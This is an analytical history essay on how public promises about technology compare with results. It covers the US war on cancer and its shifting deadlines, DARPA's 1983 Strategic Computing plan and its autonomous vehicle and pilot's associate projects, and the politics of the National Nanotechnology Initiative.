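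In 1986 John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at the National Cancer Institute for more than twenty years, and Elaine Smith, an epidemiologist, published *Progress Against Cancer?* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined. That rate had risen by about 9 per cent between 1962 and 1982, from roughly 170 to 185 per 100,000. They concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer, and that 35 years of effort focused largely on treatment had been a "qualified failure". They wanted more research on prevention.

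Bailar and Smith preferred mortality rates to survival rates because survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a man has a tumour that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If a scan finds it when he is 64, he counts as a five-year survivor but still dies at 70, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias.

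Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year are diagnosed with a cancer and 600 die of it within five years, a survival rate of 40 per cent. If a new test finds harmless tumours in another 1,000 people each year, survival among the 2,000 patients rises to 70 per cent, even though 600 still die.

Survival and mortality can rise together even when treatment really has improved. If 100 people in a town get cancer each year and 60 die of it, survival is 40 per cent. Better drugs might raise that to 50 per cent, but if smoking has meanwhile increased cases to 130, deaths will rise to 65.

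In 1987 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined survival figures for twelve common cancers between 1950 and 1982. Its report, *Cancer Patient Survival: What Progress Has Been Made?*, found that survival had improved for most of them, but that many of the gains were small and the published statistics overstated some of them, partly for the reasons above.

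The institute and its defenders had several replies to this kind of criticism, and some of them were good:

- Bailar and Smith's data ended in 1982, and many of the people who died that year had fallen ill before the newest treatments reached ordinary hospitals.
- Lung cancer accounted for the rise, and death rates from many other cancers were stable or falling.
- Death rates were falling among children and younger adults, but this hardly showed in the total because most people who die of cancer are old.

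In 1990 a committee set up by the institute concluded that no single statistic could measure progress against cancer. This is true, but it also suited an agency whose most prominent statistic was getting worse. The reply about lung cancer supports Bailar and Smith's argument as much as it weakens it. If smoking was driving the total, prevention was the obvious way to reduce it, and the campaigners of 1969 had made no exception for lung cancer, the most common fatal kind, when they promised to conquer cancer.

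Bailar returned to the question in 1997 with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated*, also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They calculated an age-adjusted cancer death rate of 200.9 per 100,000 for 1994, 6 per cent higher than in 1970. But the rate had levelled off and then fallen by 1 per cent between 1991 and 1994. They credited most of the improvement to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing".

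By then the NCI was also citing a fall in the death rate of nearly 3 per cent between 1991 and 1995, which it had announced in late 1996. Richard Klausner, the NCI's director, defended the slow pace on ABC News in 1998 by saying that "the problem is incredibly hard", a fair answer that scientists could have given just as truthfully in 1970.

### New dates: 2000, 2015 and 2047

The first big renewal of the promise came from inside the government in the mid-1980s, when the NCI, under its director Vincent DeVita, set a goal of halving the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000. This promise was better than the one for 1976 because it had a numerical target and a plan. The plan, set out in *Cancer Control Objectives for the Nation* (1986), relied on less smoking, better diets, more screening and faster spread of the best treatments. Bailar and Smith saw nothing in the trend to justify hopes of a large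 fall by 2000, and they were right. On the scale that federal statisticians now use, the rate fell by about 4 per cent, from 207.9 per 100,000 in 1980 to 199.6 in 2000.

In 2003, three years after that deadline, another director, Andrew von Eschenbach, committed the institute to the more ambitious goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. The institute used the same date in its 2004 plan for cancer nanotechnology. Many cancer researchers thought the goal unrealistic. Von Eschenbach defended it by saying he hadn't promised a cure, since patients might live with cancer as a chronic disease and die of something else. But his goal was in one respect stricter than a cure, because a single death from cancer in 2015 would mean it had not been met. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer that year.

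The American Cancer Society had set a more modest goal for the same year, to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. By the society's own assessment, the rate fell by 26 per cent, about half the reduction it had aimed for. Although the society missed its goal, the public could see how much progress had been made towards it, which von Eschenbach's all-or-nothing goal did not allow.

In a 2021 interview with *The ASCO Post*, a newspaper for cancer doctors, von Eschenbach called "cure" a "political word" that people had understood in 1971. He still thought it rational to say that cancer could be eliminated as a threat to human life, but this time he gave no year.

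The comparison with the space programme returned in 2016, when the Obama administration announced a Cancer Moonshot under Vice President Joe Biden. It aimed to achieve a decade's worth of progress in five years, a goal that is hard to check because nobody had defined how much progress a normal decade brings. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, criticised the comparison. He said in the centre's anniversary history that the moon landing was mainly a feat of engineering, because NASA had the physics it needed when it planned the missions, while cancer researchers still lacked some of the basic science. Spiegelman had made much the same point during the debate over the 1971 act.

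President Biden relaunched the Moonshot in 2022 with the measurable goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. That requires an average fall of about 2.7 per cent a year. The rate fell by about 2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2019, so the target is ambitious but not absurd.

The people who set these deadlines were seldom still in office when the dates arrived. DeVita left the institute in 1988, twelve years before his deadline. Von Eschenbach left in 2006, nine years before his, and went on to run the Food and Drug Administration. Whoever directs the institute in 2047 will have to answer for a target that someone else set.

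### Money and mortality since 1970

The table below shows the institute's appropriations by fiscal year and the national death rate. The appropriations are not adjusted for inflation. The death rates come from the National Center for Health Statistics, which adjusts them to the age mix of the US population in 2000.

| Year | NCI budget | Cancer deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $181 million | 198.6 |
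| 1980 | $1.0 billion | 207.9 |
| 1990 | $1.7 billion | 216.0 |
| 2000 | $3.3 billion | 199.6 |
| 2010 | $5.1 billion | 172.8 |
| 2015 | $5.0 billion | 158.5 |
| 2023 | $7.3 billion | 141.8 |

The budget still rose after the criticism of 1975, from about $690 million that year to $760 million in 1976 and $815 million in 1977. Between 1971 and 1975 it had tripled while consumer prices rose by about a third, but from 1975 to 1980 it grew slightly more slowly than prices. The National Library of Medicine's historians write that spending under the act barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s, but this is true only of the second half of the decade.

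The institute's budget had its first serious fall in real terms between 1980 and 1983, when it stayed at about $1 billion while inflation reduced its value by nearly a fifth. Disappointment with the cancer programme may have contributed, but high inflation and the Reagan administration's restraint on domestic spending are enough to explain the fall. The budget was growing again when Bailar and Smith published their article, and it roughly doubled between 1990 and 2000, although the institute was on course to miss its target for 2000 by a wide margin. Another long decline in real terms began after 2003, as Congress ended several years of rapid growth for the whole NIH. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the institute's budget to about $4.5 billion, as part of a much larger cut to the NIH, but Congress did not agree.

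The cancer death rate peaked in 1991, twenty years after Nixon signed the act and fifteen after the bicentennial, and by 2023 it had fallen by 34 per cent. Five-year survival has reached 70 per cent, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, though that figure has the weaknesses described above. The society still expected more than 600,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. That is nearly twice as many as in 1970, because the population is larger and older.

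It is hard to say how much of the fall in the death rate the 1971 programme caused. Brawley told Retro Report that the act may have contributed less than the surgeon general's 1964 announcement that smoking causes lung cancer. A 2024 study in *JAMA Oncology*, led by NCI researchers, gives him some support. Katrina Goddard and colleagues estimated that prevention and screening accounted for 80 per cent of the roughly 5.9 million deaths from five major cancers that the United States avoided between 1975 and 2020. These estimates come from models, and federal research contributed to prevention and screening as well as to drugs. They still suggest that Bailar was largely right about where the gains would come from, but too pessimistic if he is read as saying that the death rate would not fall.

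The programme's defenders point to its benefits for basic biology. Thompson notes that within ten years of the signing, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in our own cells. He also says research funded under the act produced the tools behind newer treatments such as immunotherapy. Brawley wishes the campaigners had described the programme as a long-term investment, but he doubts the public would have accepted it if they had realised it was a commitment of 40, 50 or 60 years.

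## Strategic Computing and the machines promised in a ten-year plan

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, issued in October 1983, included ten-year time lines for chips, computers, software and three military machines. The campaigners who wanted a cure for cancer by 1976 had set a date but no schedule for reaching it. The plan's promises are therefore easier to check than theirs, although it is harder to find out who made them.

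### Kahn, Cooper and the unsigned time lines

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had done important early work on computer networks. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Kahn thought that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with more good ideas than money. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years on better chips, faster computers and artificial intelligence, which he called the technology base. He was sure this work would lead to military uses, but he thought nobody could say in advance which ones or when. He liked to compare the research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, which would have been pointless if the explorers had already known what they would find.

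Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed about the research but didn't think he could sell it in that form. He had tried the idea out privately on influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it, but he concluded that a request for $600 million or more needed a clear practical benefit. He wanted named machines, target dates and ways of measuring progress. Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, partly met these demands. It included three military applications but allotted them only $130.5 million of the $689 million proposed for the first phase.

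That September Kahn went into hospital for an operation, and Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had joined DARPA the month before, to rewrite the plan. She and her colleagues put the applications first, one for each armed service. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help fly and fight, and the Navy a battle management system for its commanders. Kahn's May draft had proposed an underwater vehicle, which suggests the planners cared more about having a vehicle than about what it was for.

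Kahn thought the new version "inflammatory". It still lacked time lines, and he agreed to supply them only if nobody's name appeared on the plan. He then asked specialists around the country, most of them from the research community DARPA already supported, where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious but not to promise the impossible. The dates therefore came largely from people who stood to benefit from the funding, and no individual had to answer for those dates afterwards.

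Kahn lost the argument about how to present the programme, but the budget was closer to what he wanted. DARPA budgeted $295 million for the first three fiscal years, with more than half for the technology base and $48 million, or about 16 per cent, for the three applications. The planners expected spending on the applications, which had been used to sell the programme, to grow quickly in the late 1980s.

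Computer scientists who heard the pitch welcomed the funding but doubted the claims. At a 1985 conference, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money." Roland and Shiman write that the scientists seemed to regard any exaggeration as DARPA's problem, and did not worry that a failure might damage the whole field's reputation. The scientists had some reason not to worry, since the money was new and did not come out of anyone else's grant.

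The most serious objections came too late to matter, in December 1984, a year after Congress had funded the programme. A Defense Science Board panel endorsed the three applications that month, but two of its members had doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought AI was less ready than the planners claimed. He feared they would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve. Robert Everett, who had worked on the country's first computerised air defence system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

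### Japan as the reason to hurry

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and hold conversations in ordinary language. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or double that, according to the magazine Creative Computing (1984).

Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), praised the project at its launch in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. But *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power by leading in computers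 that handled knowledge, and that a large American project was essential to national defence.

Cooper, Kahn and others visited Japan and came back thinking the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong path. Many in Congress were more alarmed. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended spending well above the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

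Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He also claimed to have gone to Japan to collect material for it. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the bill that funded Strategic Computing.

Cooper admitted that he used a threat he didn't believe in to win money. Officials rarely admit this so plainly, but he was not the only one to use the threat this way. In June 1992, as the Japanese project was ending, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated its scope and threat to get more government support. (Jessica Taylor, a critic of short AI forecasts, later quoted this report.) These sources were anonymous and were describing other people's motives ten years later,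 so Cooper's statement about himself is better evidence.

The *Times* also reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, replied that outsiders had exaggerated those goals from the start, which made the results look worse than they were. His reply has some merit. Garvey points out that the project was basic research, with no plans to develop commercial products or take over the world economy. When Creative Computing interviewed Fuchi in 1984, he repeatedly stressed the long term and the need for other countries to cooperate.

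But the Japanese researchers had also made some large claims. They had at first said they would build a machine with 1,000 parallel processors, and the one they were showing in 1989 had 64, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven called the project a major success in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), but accepted that some of its estimates for speech processing had been too ambitious. Spending was close to what the government had announced. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

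### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA's planners described a driverless scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. They estimated that its vision system would need to carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers in 1983 could carry out 30 to 40 million. The scout's computer also had to weigh no more than 200 to 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

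Clinton Kelly, who organised the vehicle programme, asked experienced researchers in computer vision how fast they could progress. He thought their answers far too conservative, so he "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected strenuously, and he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they still considered too hard. If the researchers' own estimates were the best evidence available, that schedule was a modest overpromise. Kelly argued that demanding targets would pull the technology along.

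In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a contract for $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option worth another $6 million. The first demonstration was due in November 1985. Late in 1984 DARPA added an easier one for May 1985. Roland and Shiman suggest it may have wanted something to show at congressional budget hearings.

Martin's engineers had to hurry, so they bought most of the parts off the shelf. They put a fibreglass shell ten feet high on an eight-wheeled chassis, with a video camera on top. Software found the edges of the road in the camera's pictures and calculated a path down the middle. In May 1985 the vehicle drove 1,016 metres along a paved road near Denver in 1,060 seconds. That is about 3.5 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk, though DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The rules allowed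 the vehicle to use stored data for up to a quarter of the course when its vision system failed. It drove 870 metres, or 86 per cent, using the vision system.

The demonstration succeeded, but it hardly tested the plan. Kelly and Cooper expected the vehicle to create demand for better vision software and parallel computers, and then to use them. But it ran on an off-the-shelf image processor and circuit boards much like personal computers. DARPA had meant the research to feed the applications, but it signed the research contracts last. Carnegie Mellon University, which was to develop the road-following software, did not receive its contract until January 1985. MIT, which was to adapt vision programs to a parallel computer, received its contract in August, three months after the demonstration.

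The November demonstration was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a T-junction, turn round and drive back, with no blind driving. The engineers added a laser scanner that measured the distance to whatever was in front.

By 1987 the vehicle could manage about 20 kilometres an hour on roads. In August of that year researchers from Hughes, another contractor, ran it about 600 metres across open country, around bushes, gullies and rocks, at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. This was the first such run using a map and on-board sensors, but the speed was about a twentieth of what DARPA's planners had in mind. DARPA ended the vehicle project in 1988.

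### The pilot's associate and battle management

The pilot's associate was a set of programs that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics, replan the mission and talk to the pilot. DARPA's planners gave few numbers for it. Their timeline for expert systems in general called for them to run at five times real time by 1993, fast enough to simulate 100 seconds of events in 20.

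According to the Good Science Project, an American group that campaigns for better science funding, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft when the main work began in 1986. Each company agreed to pay half the development costs because it hoped for an advantage in bidding to build the Air Force's next fighter.

Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The programs dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But they took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight, which was far too slow to advise a pilot closing on an enemy aircraft. The developers weren't worried, because they had not used the fastest computers available and expected much better ones by about 1990. Meeting the 1993 figure would still have required programs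 thirty times as fast.

The Air Force was pleased with this demonstration and wanted a system it could fly within three years. In November 1989 Lockheed showed a second version that ran on newer machines and could reason from less reliable sensor data. The project ended around 1991 without producing a system the Air Force could fly.

For battle management, DARPA's planners wanted an expert system that would estimate what enemy forces were doing, suggest strikes, simulate the results and explain its reasoning. They thought this would take about 20,000 rules, while existing expert systems had about 2,000. The Navy tried early versions at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii. By 1986 the developers had a language program with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words ready for testing there.

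Speech recognition made solid progress too. In his May 1983 draft, Kahn aimed for programs that could understand 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a program that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy. That was a tenth of Kahn's target for the office, but he had set no date for reaching it, so the researchers had not missed a deadline.

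### Why a dated milestone is easier to fail

DARPA's planners described the programme's overall goal as a broad base of "machine intelligence technology". An official could defend almost any result as progress towards that goal. A milestone for a vehicle, however, specifies a task, a speed and a year, and missing any of them counts as failure.

Milestones also depend on other milestones. Suppose a cross-country drive needs vision software, planning software, a parallel computer and new chips, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four will be ready is only 41 per cent. Each team can therefore be fairly confident about its own part even though the drive is more likely than not to be late. Kahn's draft of the plan had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are hard to schedule.

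Managers are much more likely to meet a milestone if they rely on existing technology, as Martin Marietta did in May 1985, but meeting it then shows little about whether the research is working. Kahn made roughly this objection. He thought engineers could keep to a timetable because they knew where they were going, while researchers had to change direction as they learned more.

His own record on this was mixed, since he left speech undated but his May draft set dates for parallel computers, with 100 processors in 1985 and 1,000 in 1987. Cooper's approach also helped taxpayers. Because the planners had written down a target of 60 kilometres an hour, anyone could see how far the vehicle was from reaching it, which was never possible with the goal of "conquering" cancer.

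The programme ended with a revised promise of the kind van Lente describes. Its managers dropped machine intelligence as a goal, kept the parts that had worked best and called the new effort "high performance computing". They offered "grand challenges" in place of thinking machines. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it was supposed to, although it had some remarkable technical successes.

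### The cuts of 1987 and 1988

AI researchers had seen funding collapse before, in the early 1970s, when DARPA, then called ARPA, cut its support after a decade of optimistic forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered colleagues who had promised too much in one proposal and felt they couldn't promise less in the next, "so they promised more". Some lost almost all the money from contracts worth two million dollars a year. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two veterans of that period, warned a meeting of AI researchers that enthusiasm was again out of control and that an "AI winter" would follow.

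Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987 and cut its AI spending sharply. Pamela McCorduck later described the cuts as deep and brutal. Over the same few years, companies lost interest in expert systems, and many of the firms that sold them shrank or closed.

The idea that DARPA was punishing AI for breaking its promises fits poorly with the timing of the 1983 plan. When Schwartz arrived, the ten-year programme was only four years old, and most of its hardest targets were not yet due. Critics were, however, saying that the promises had failed. In 1986 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that buyers were finally discovering what expert systems could really do, and that it seemed unfair to blame managers who couldn't sell a product that fell short of its promises.

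Projects also ended despite successful tests. DARPA ended the land vehicle project in 1988, although the vehicle had passed its first public test. The pilot's associate did well in both its demonstrations but lasted only about two years after the second. If missed milestones had been the main cause, projects that met theirs should have lasted longer.

There are at least three rival explanations:

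- **Schwartz's priorities.** Wikipedia's *Strategic Computing Initiative* reports that he wanted DARPA to "surf" rather than "dog paddle", by which he meant backing only the most promising technologies. He did not think AI was the next wave. This explains best why AI lost money while parallel computing went on to become the centre of the successor programme.
- **Defence budgets.** US defence spending peaked in real terms in 1985, and a deficit law passed that December forced further cuts. DARPA's managers therefore had less room for long bets before Schwartz arrived. But a general squeeze doesn't explain why AI suffered more than other kinds of computing.
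- **The market for Lisp machines.** These were expensive computers built to run programs in Lisp, the main AI programming language. Sales collapsed from 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to do the same work. This ruined several companies that people associated with AI, though mostly because their hardware had become obsolete. Developers of the pilot's associate made a similar change themselves when they moved to newer machines and faster programming languages.

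Schwartz's priorities seem to be the most direct cause at DARPA, but they weren't completely separate from the broken promises. A new director who decides that AI isn't the next wave is partly judging what it has produced so far. He might have judged it less harshly if its supporters had claimed less in 1983, or he might have reached the same view even if they had promised nothing, because parallel computers looked more exciting. The evidence supports calling disappointment a contributing cause, but it doesn't show that the cuts would have been smaller without the overpromising.

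### The claim that AI paid for itself

In 1991, during the Gulf crisis, the US military used a program called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies. It could schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that had once taken weeks. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat DARPA's statement that DART alone more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

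DART seems to have been useful, but the claim about repayment is weaker. DARPA was assessing its own spending, and the value of a faster plan depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without it. The comparison also covers 30 years of AI research rather than Strategic Computing alone. Even if the sum is right, a logistics program was not one of the three applications that Cooper had sold to Congress. DART is good evidence for Kahn's view that useful things come out of a technology base in ways nobody can predict.

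Other claims of success come mainly from people who took part or who admire the agency. Roland and Shiman found that most veterans of the programme believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. The Good Science Project, which presents DARPA as a model for other funders, says that lessons and components from the pilot's associate were used in later systems. This may well be true, but it is a different result from the one the Air Force expected.

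### Garvey's argument about insider histories

Colin Garvey, a historian of technology, thinks people keep misunderstanding episodes like this because AI researchers and their associates have written most of the histories. He argues that these accounts pass over the early failures, making people more likely to repeat them, and usually describe events from an American point of view.

He describes a pattern in which researchers first win money with promises. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". ARPA funded them and other AI pioneers generously for the next decade. When the machines did not appear, AI researchers lost the credibility they needed to make further promises. Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, then turned to a threat. If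 funders no longer believed that Americans would soon build intelligent machines, they might still fear that the Japanese would.

Garvey treats the threat as another form of promise, because both depend on the listener believing that the technology is close. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed this in 1983. In his review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that American researchers had claimed 25 years earlier to be close to what Japan was now promising.

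After the Fifth Generation project ended, Garvey writes, American computer scientists called it a failure, and many claimed they had never taken the threat seriously. They did not judge Strategic Computing by the same standard. Cooper's story about trundling out the Japanese may also reflect hindsight, since he told it years later. Kahn's proposal of September 1982 had warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI as it had in memory chips, and he and Cooper may have been more worried then than they later remembered.

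Part of Garvey's account does not fit the order of events. He presents Strategic Computing and an industry research consortium called MCC as responses that followed within months of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. But Kahn had written his first proposal the year before the book came out, and companies had formed MCC in January 1983. Feigenbaum said that the book had "a huge influence" because it won over congressional staff, and that it "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing. The book probably helped to sell an existing plan rather than inspiring one. Garvey also links broken promises to the collapse of the late 1980s without considering defence budgets or cheaper workstations.

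Garvey's complaint about insiders also needs some qualification. Moravec's description of researchers promising more and more comes from a history by Daniel Crevier, one of the insiders Garvey criticises, and Feigenbaum made his remark in an interview with another, Nils Nilsson. The insiders did record the embarrassing details, but they were less inclined to compare the promises with the results and ask who had gained from them.

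Roland and Shiman came closer to doing that in a history DARPA had commissioned in the early 1990s. A new office director, Howard Frank, then decided that the agency should not sponsor the work. According to Roland, Frank reasoned that readers would dismiss a favourable history as a whitewash, while DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Frank changed his mind twice, the money ran out before the book was finished, and Roland's university helped cover the shortfall.

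## The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the molecular machines it did not fund

Robert Cooper promoted Strategic Computing by promising three military machines, and DARPA at least tried to build them. Supporters of the engineer Eric Drexler think the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) did worse, because Congress funded it to get the molecular machines Drexler had described and the agencies then spent the money on ordinary chemistry and materials science. Others, including the physicist Richard Jones, think this account is badly misleading. If Drexler's supporters are right, the NNI broke its main promise at the start; otherwise, it should be judged only on what its own advocates said.

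### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until the right ones react. Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, wanted machines to control where molecules react. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny programmable arm would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and hold it there until it bonded.

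Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, studied one such step with a colleague. An arm touches a diamond surface with a tool that carries a carbon atom at its tip, and the atom bonds to the surface. The arm twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the atom and the tool. It then pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the atom on the surface. The evidence for this came from quantum chemistry calculations, according to *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of molecular manufacturing from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

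One arm working alone would be too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. To solve this, Drexler proposed in 1986 a machine that could copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, and together they could build the gram in about eight days.

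The same arithmetic frightened people, because uncontrolled self-copying machines could consume whatever they were made from. Drexler himself warned of this and called it "gray goo". By 2003 he and his supporters were describing desktop factories that would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines.

### What Smalley and Clinton promised

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, became the NNI's best-known scientific advocate. On 22 June 1999, he and three others testified before a House science subcommittee. AIP's *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), a report for physicists, quotes him as saying, "It's amazing what one can do just by putting atoms where you want them."

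Smalley, who was having chemotherapy for lymphoma, used his own illness to explain what the research could do. He called chemotherapy a "blunt tool" and said that in twenty years doctors would no longer need it, because they would have drugs that acted as "nanoscale cancer-seeking missiles". He said he might not live to see this happen but was confident that it would. Smalley died in October 2005, and his former student Jim Heath read Smalley's remarks about chemotherapy to the Senate Commerce Committee in about 2008.

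Smalley put a date on this forecast while he was asking for money. According to a reference work from ABC-CLIO, he wanted Congress to double federal spending on nanoscale research to about $460 million within three years. He had some evidence for the general idea, since a drug that targeted lymphoma cells had been on the market since 1997, but he seems to have had none for the date. He was franker about business. As part of his case for public money, he told the subcommittee that a product might take 10 or 20 years and that a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company yet.

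Merkle also testified. He compared the work ahead to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets, and listed self-replicating systems among the fields it would need. The subcommittee heard on the same day from one of Drexler's closest allies and from the man who later became his fiercest critic, and AIP mentions no disagreement between them.

Seven months later Clinton asked for about $500 million in a speech at Caltech. He recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman had asked there, some 40 years earlier, what would happen if people could "arrange the atoms one by one the way we want them". (The official transcript misnames Feynman as "Richard Symonds".) A picture of the Western hemisphere made from gold atoms hung behind Clinton as he spoke.

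Clinton was more careful than Smalley. He introduced the super-strong materials, the sugar-cube library and the early detection of tumours with "Just imagine", and a White House (2000) fact sheet said such breakthroughs "may be possible". The prepared text of his speech said some goals "may take 20 or more" years, but Clinton changed "may" to "will" when he spoke, which made the wait sound more certain.

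White House officials had worked with researchers to find goals that were ambitious but plausible and easy to explain to the public. None of Clinton's three examples required a molecular factory. But he had borrowed his question about atoms from the lecture that Drexler's supporters treat as the origin of molecular manufacturing, so a listener who knew Drexler's work could easily have thought Clinton was proposing to fund it.

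### A definition based on size

The White House budget office had to tell agencies which projects counted as nanotechnology. Its definition, which the National Research Council reproduced in 2002, covered research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres on structures whose size gave them new properties. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A strand of DNA is about 2 nanometres wide, and a human hair is around 80,000.

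Drexler wanted to use machines to put molecules in place. The official definition of nanotechnology was based on size, not method, so it covered his approach but also much unrelated chemistry, materials science and electronics. Smalley was open about wanting this. In remarks that AIP published in 2000, he said the physical sciences needed "a big boost" after many years of flat funding, and that research in chemistry, physics and materials was "at the core of nanotechnology".

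A broad definition also rewarded agencies for relabelling existing work. Federal nanotechnology spending rose by about $140 million in fiscal 2002, but some officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 per cent of the increase (about $35 million to $42 million) came from existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

In April 2000, while Congress was considering the NNI's first budget, Bill Joy published an article in *Wired* that frightened many readers. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He warned that self-replicating machines could get out of control and urged scientists to give up some lines of research. The fear persisted in 2003, when the House Science Committee heard from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil at its hearing on *The Societal Implications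 of Nanotechnology*.

Smalley responded by calling such machines "an impossible, childish fantasy" in an essay excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. In the same essay, he praised technology that would build "one atom at a time".

Richard Smalley made his scientific argument against Eric Drexler's molecular machines in *Scientific American* in September 2001. To put an atom in place, he wrote, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it. That would take many "fingers", which would not all fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. Enzymes already guide chemical reactions without them, and so do ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells.

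*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange on 1 December 2003. By then Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that it would have to work in water and so could make little more than the "meat and bone of biology". Drexler answered that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes work without water, according to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003).

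Drexler came out ahead in the argument about fingers, since Smalley stopped defending his position. Drexler's point about enzymes proves less than his supporters claim, because an enzyme that works in a solvent doesn't show that a machine could build a block of diamond. Drexler's side had only calculations to support that claim.

The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley was trying to protect the government funding his research depended on. The evidence for this is indirect. Rudy Baum, the magazine's deputy editor, wrote that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific" because Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley also ended the exchange by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". But he could have worried about public support and also sincerely believed the machines were impossible.

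### What the 2003 law says

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the magazine appeared. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years.

An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically possible and, if so, a timeline and research agenda. Late in the process, Congress changed this to a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure without a machine placing them. Chemists had already done this many times. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that sympathised with Drexler, said the change made the study useless. It also reported that an official at the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's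 president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" was responsible.

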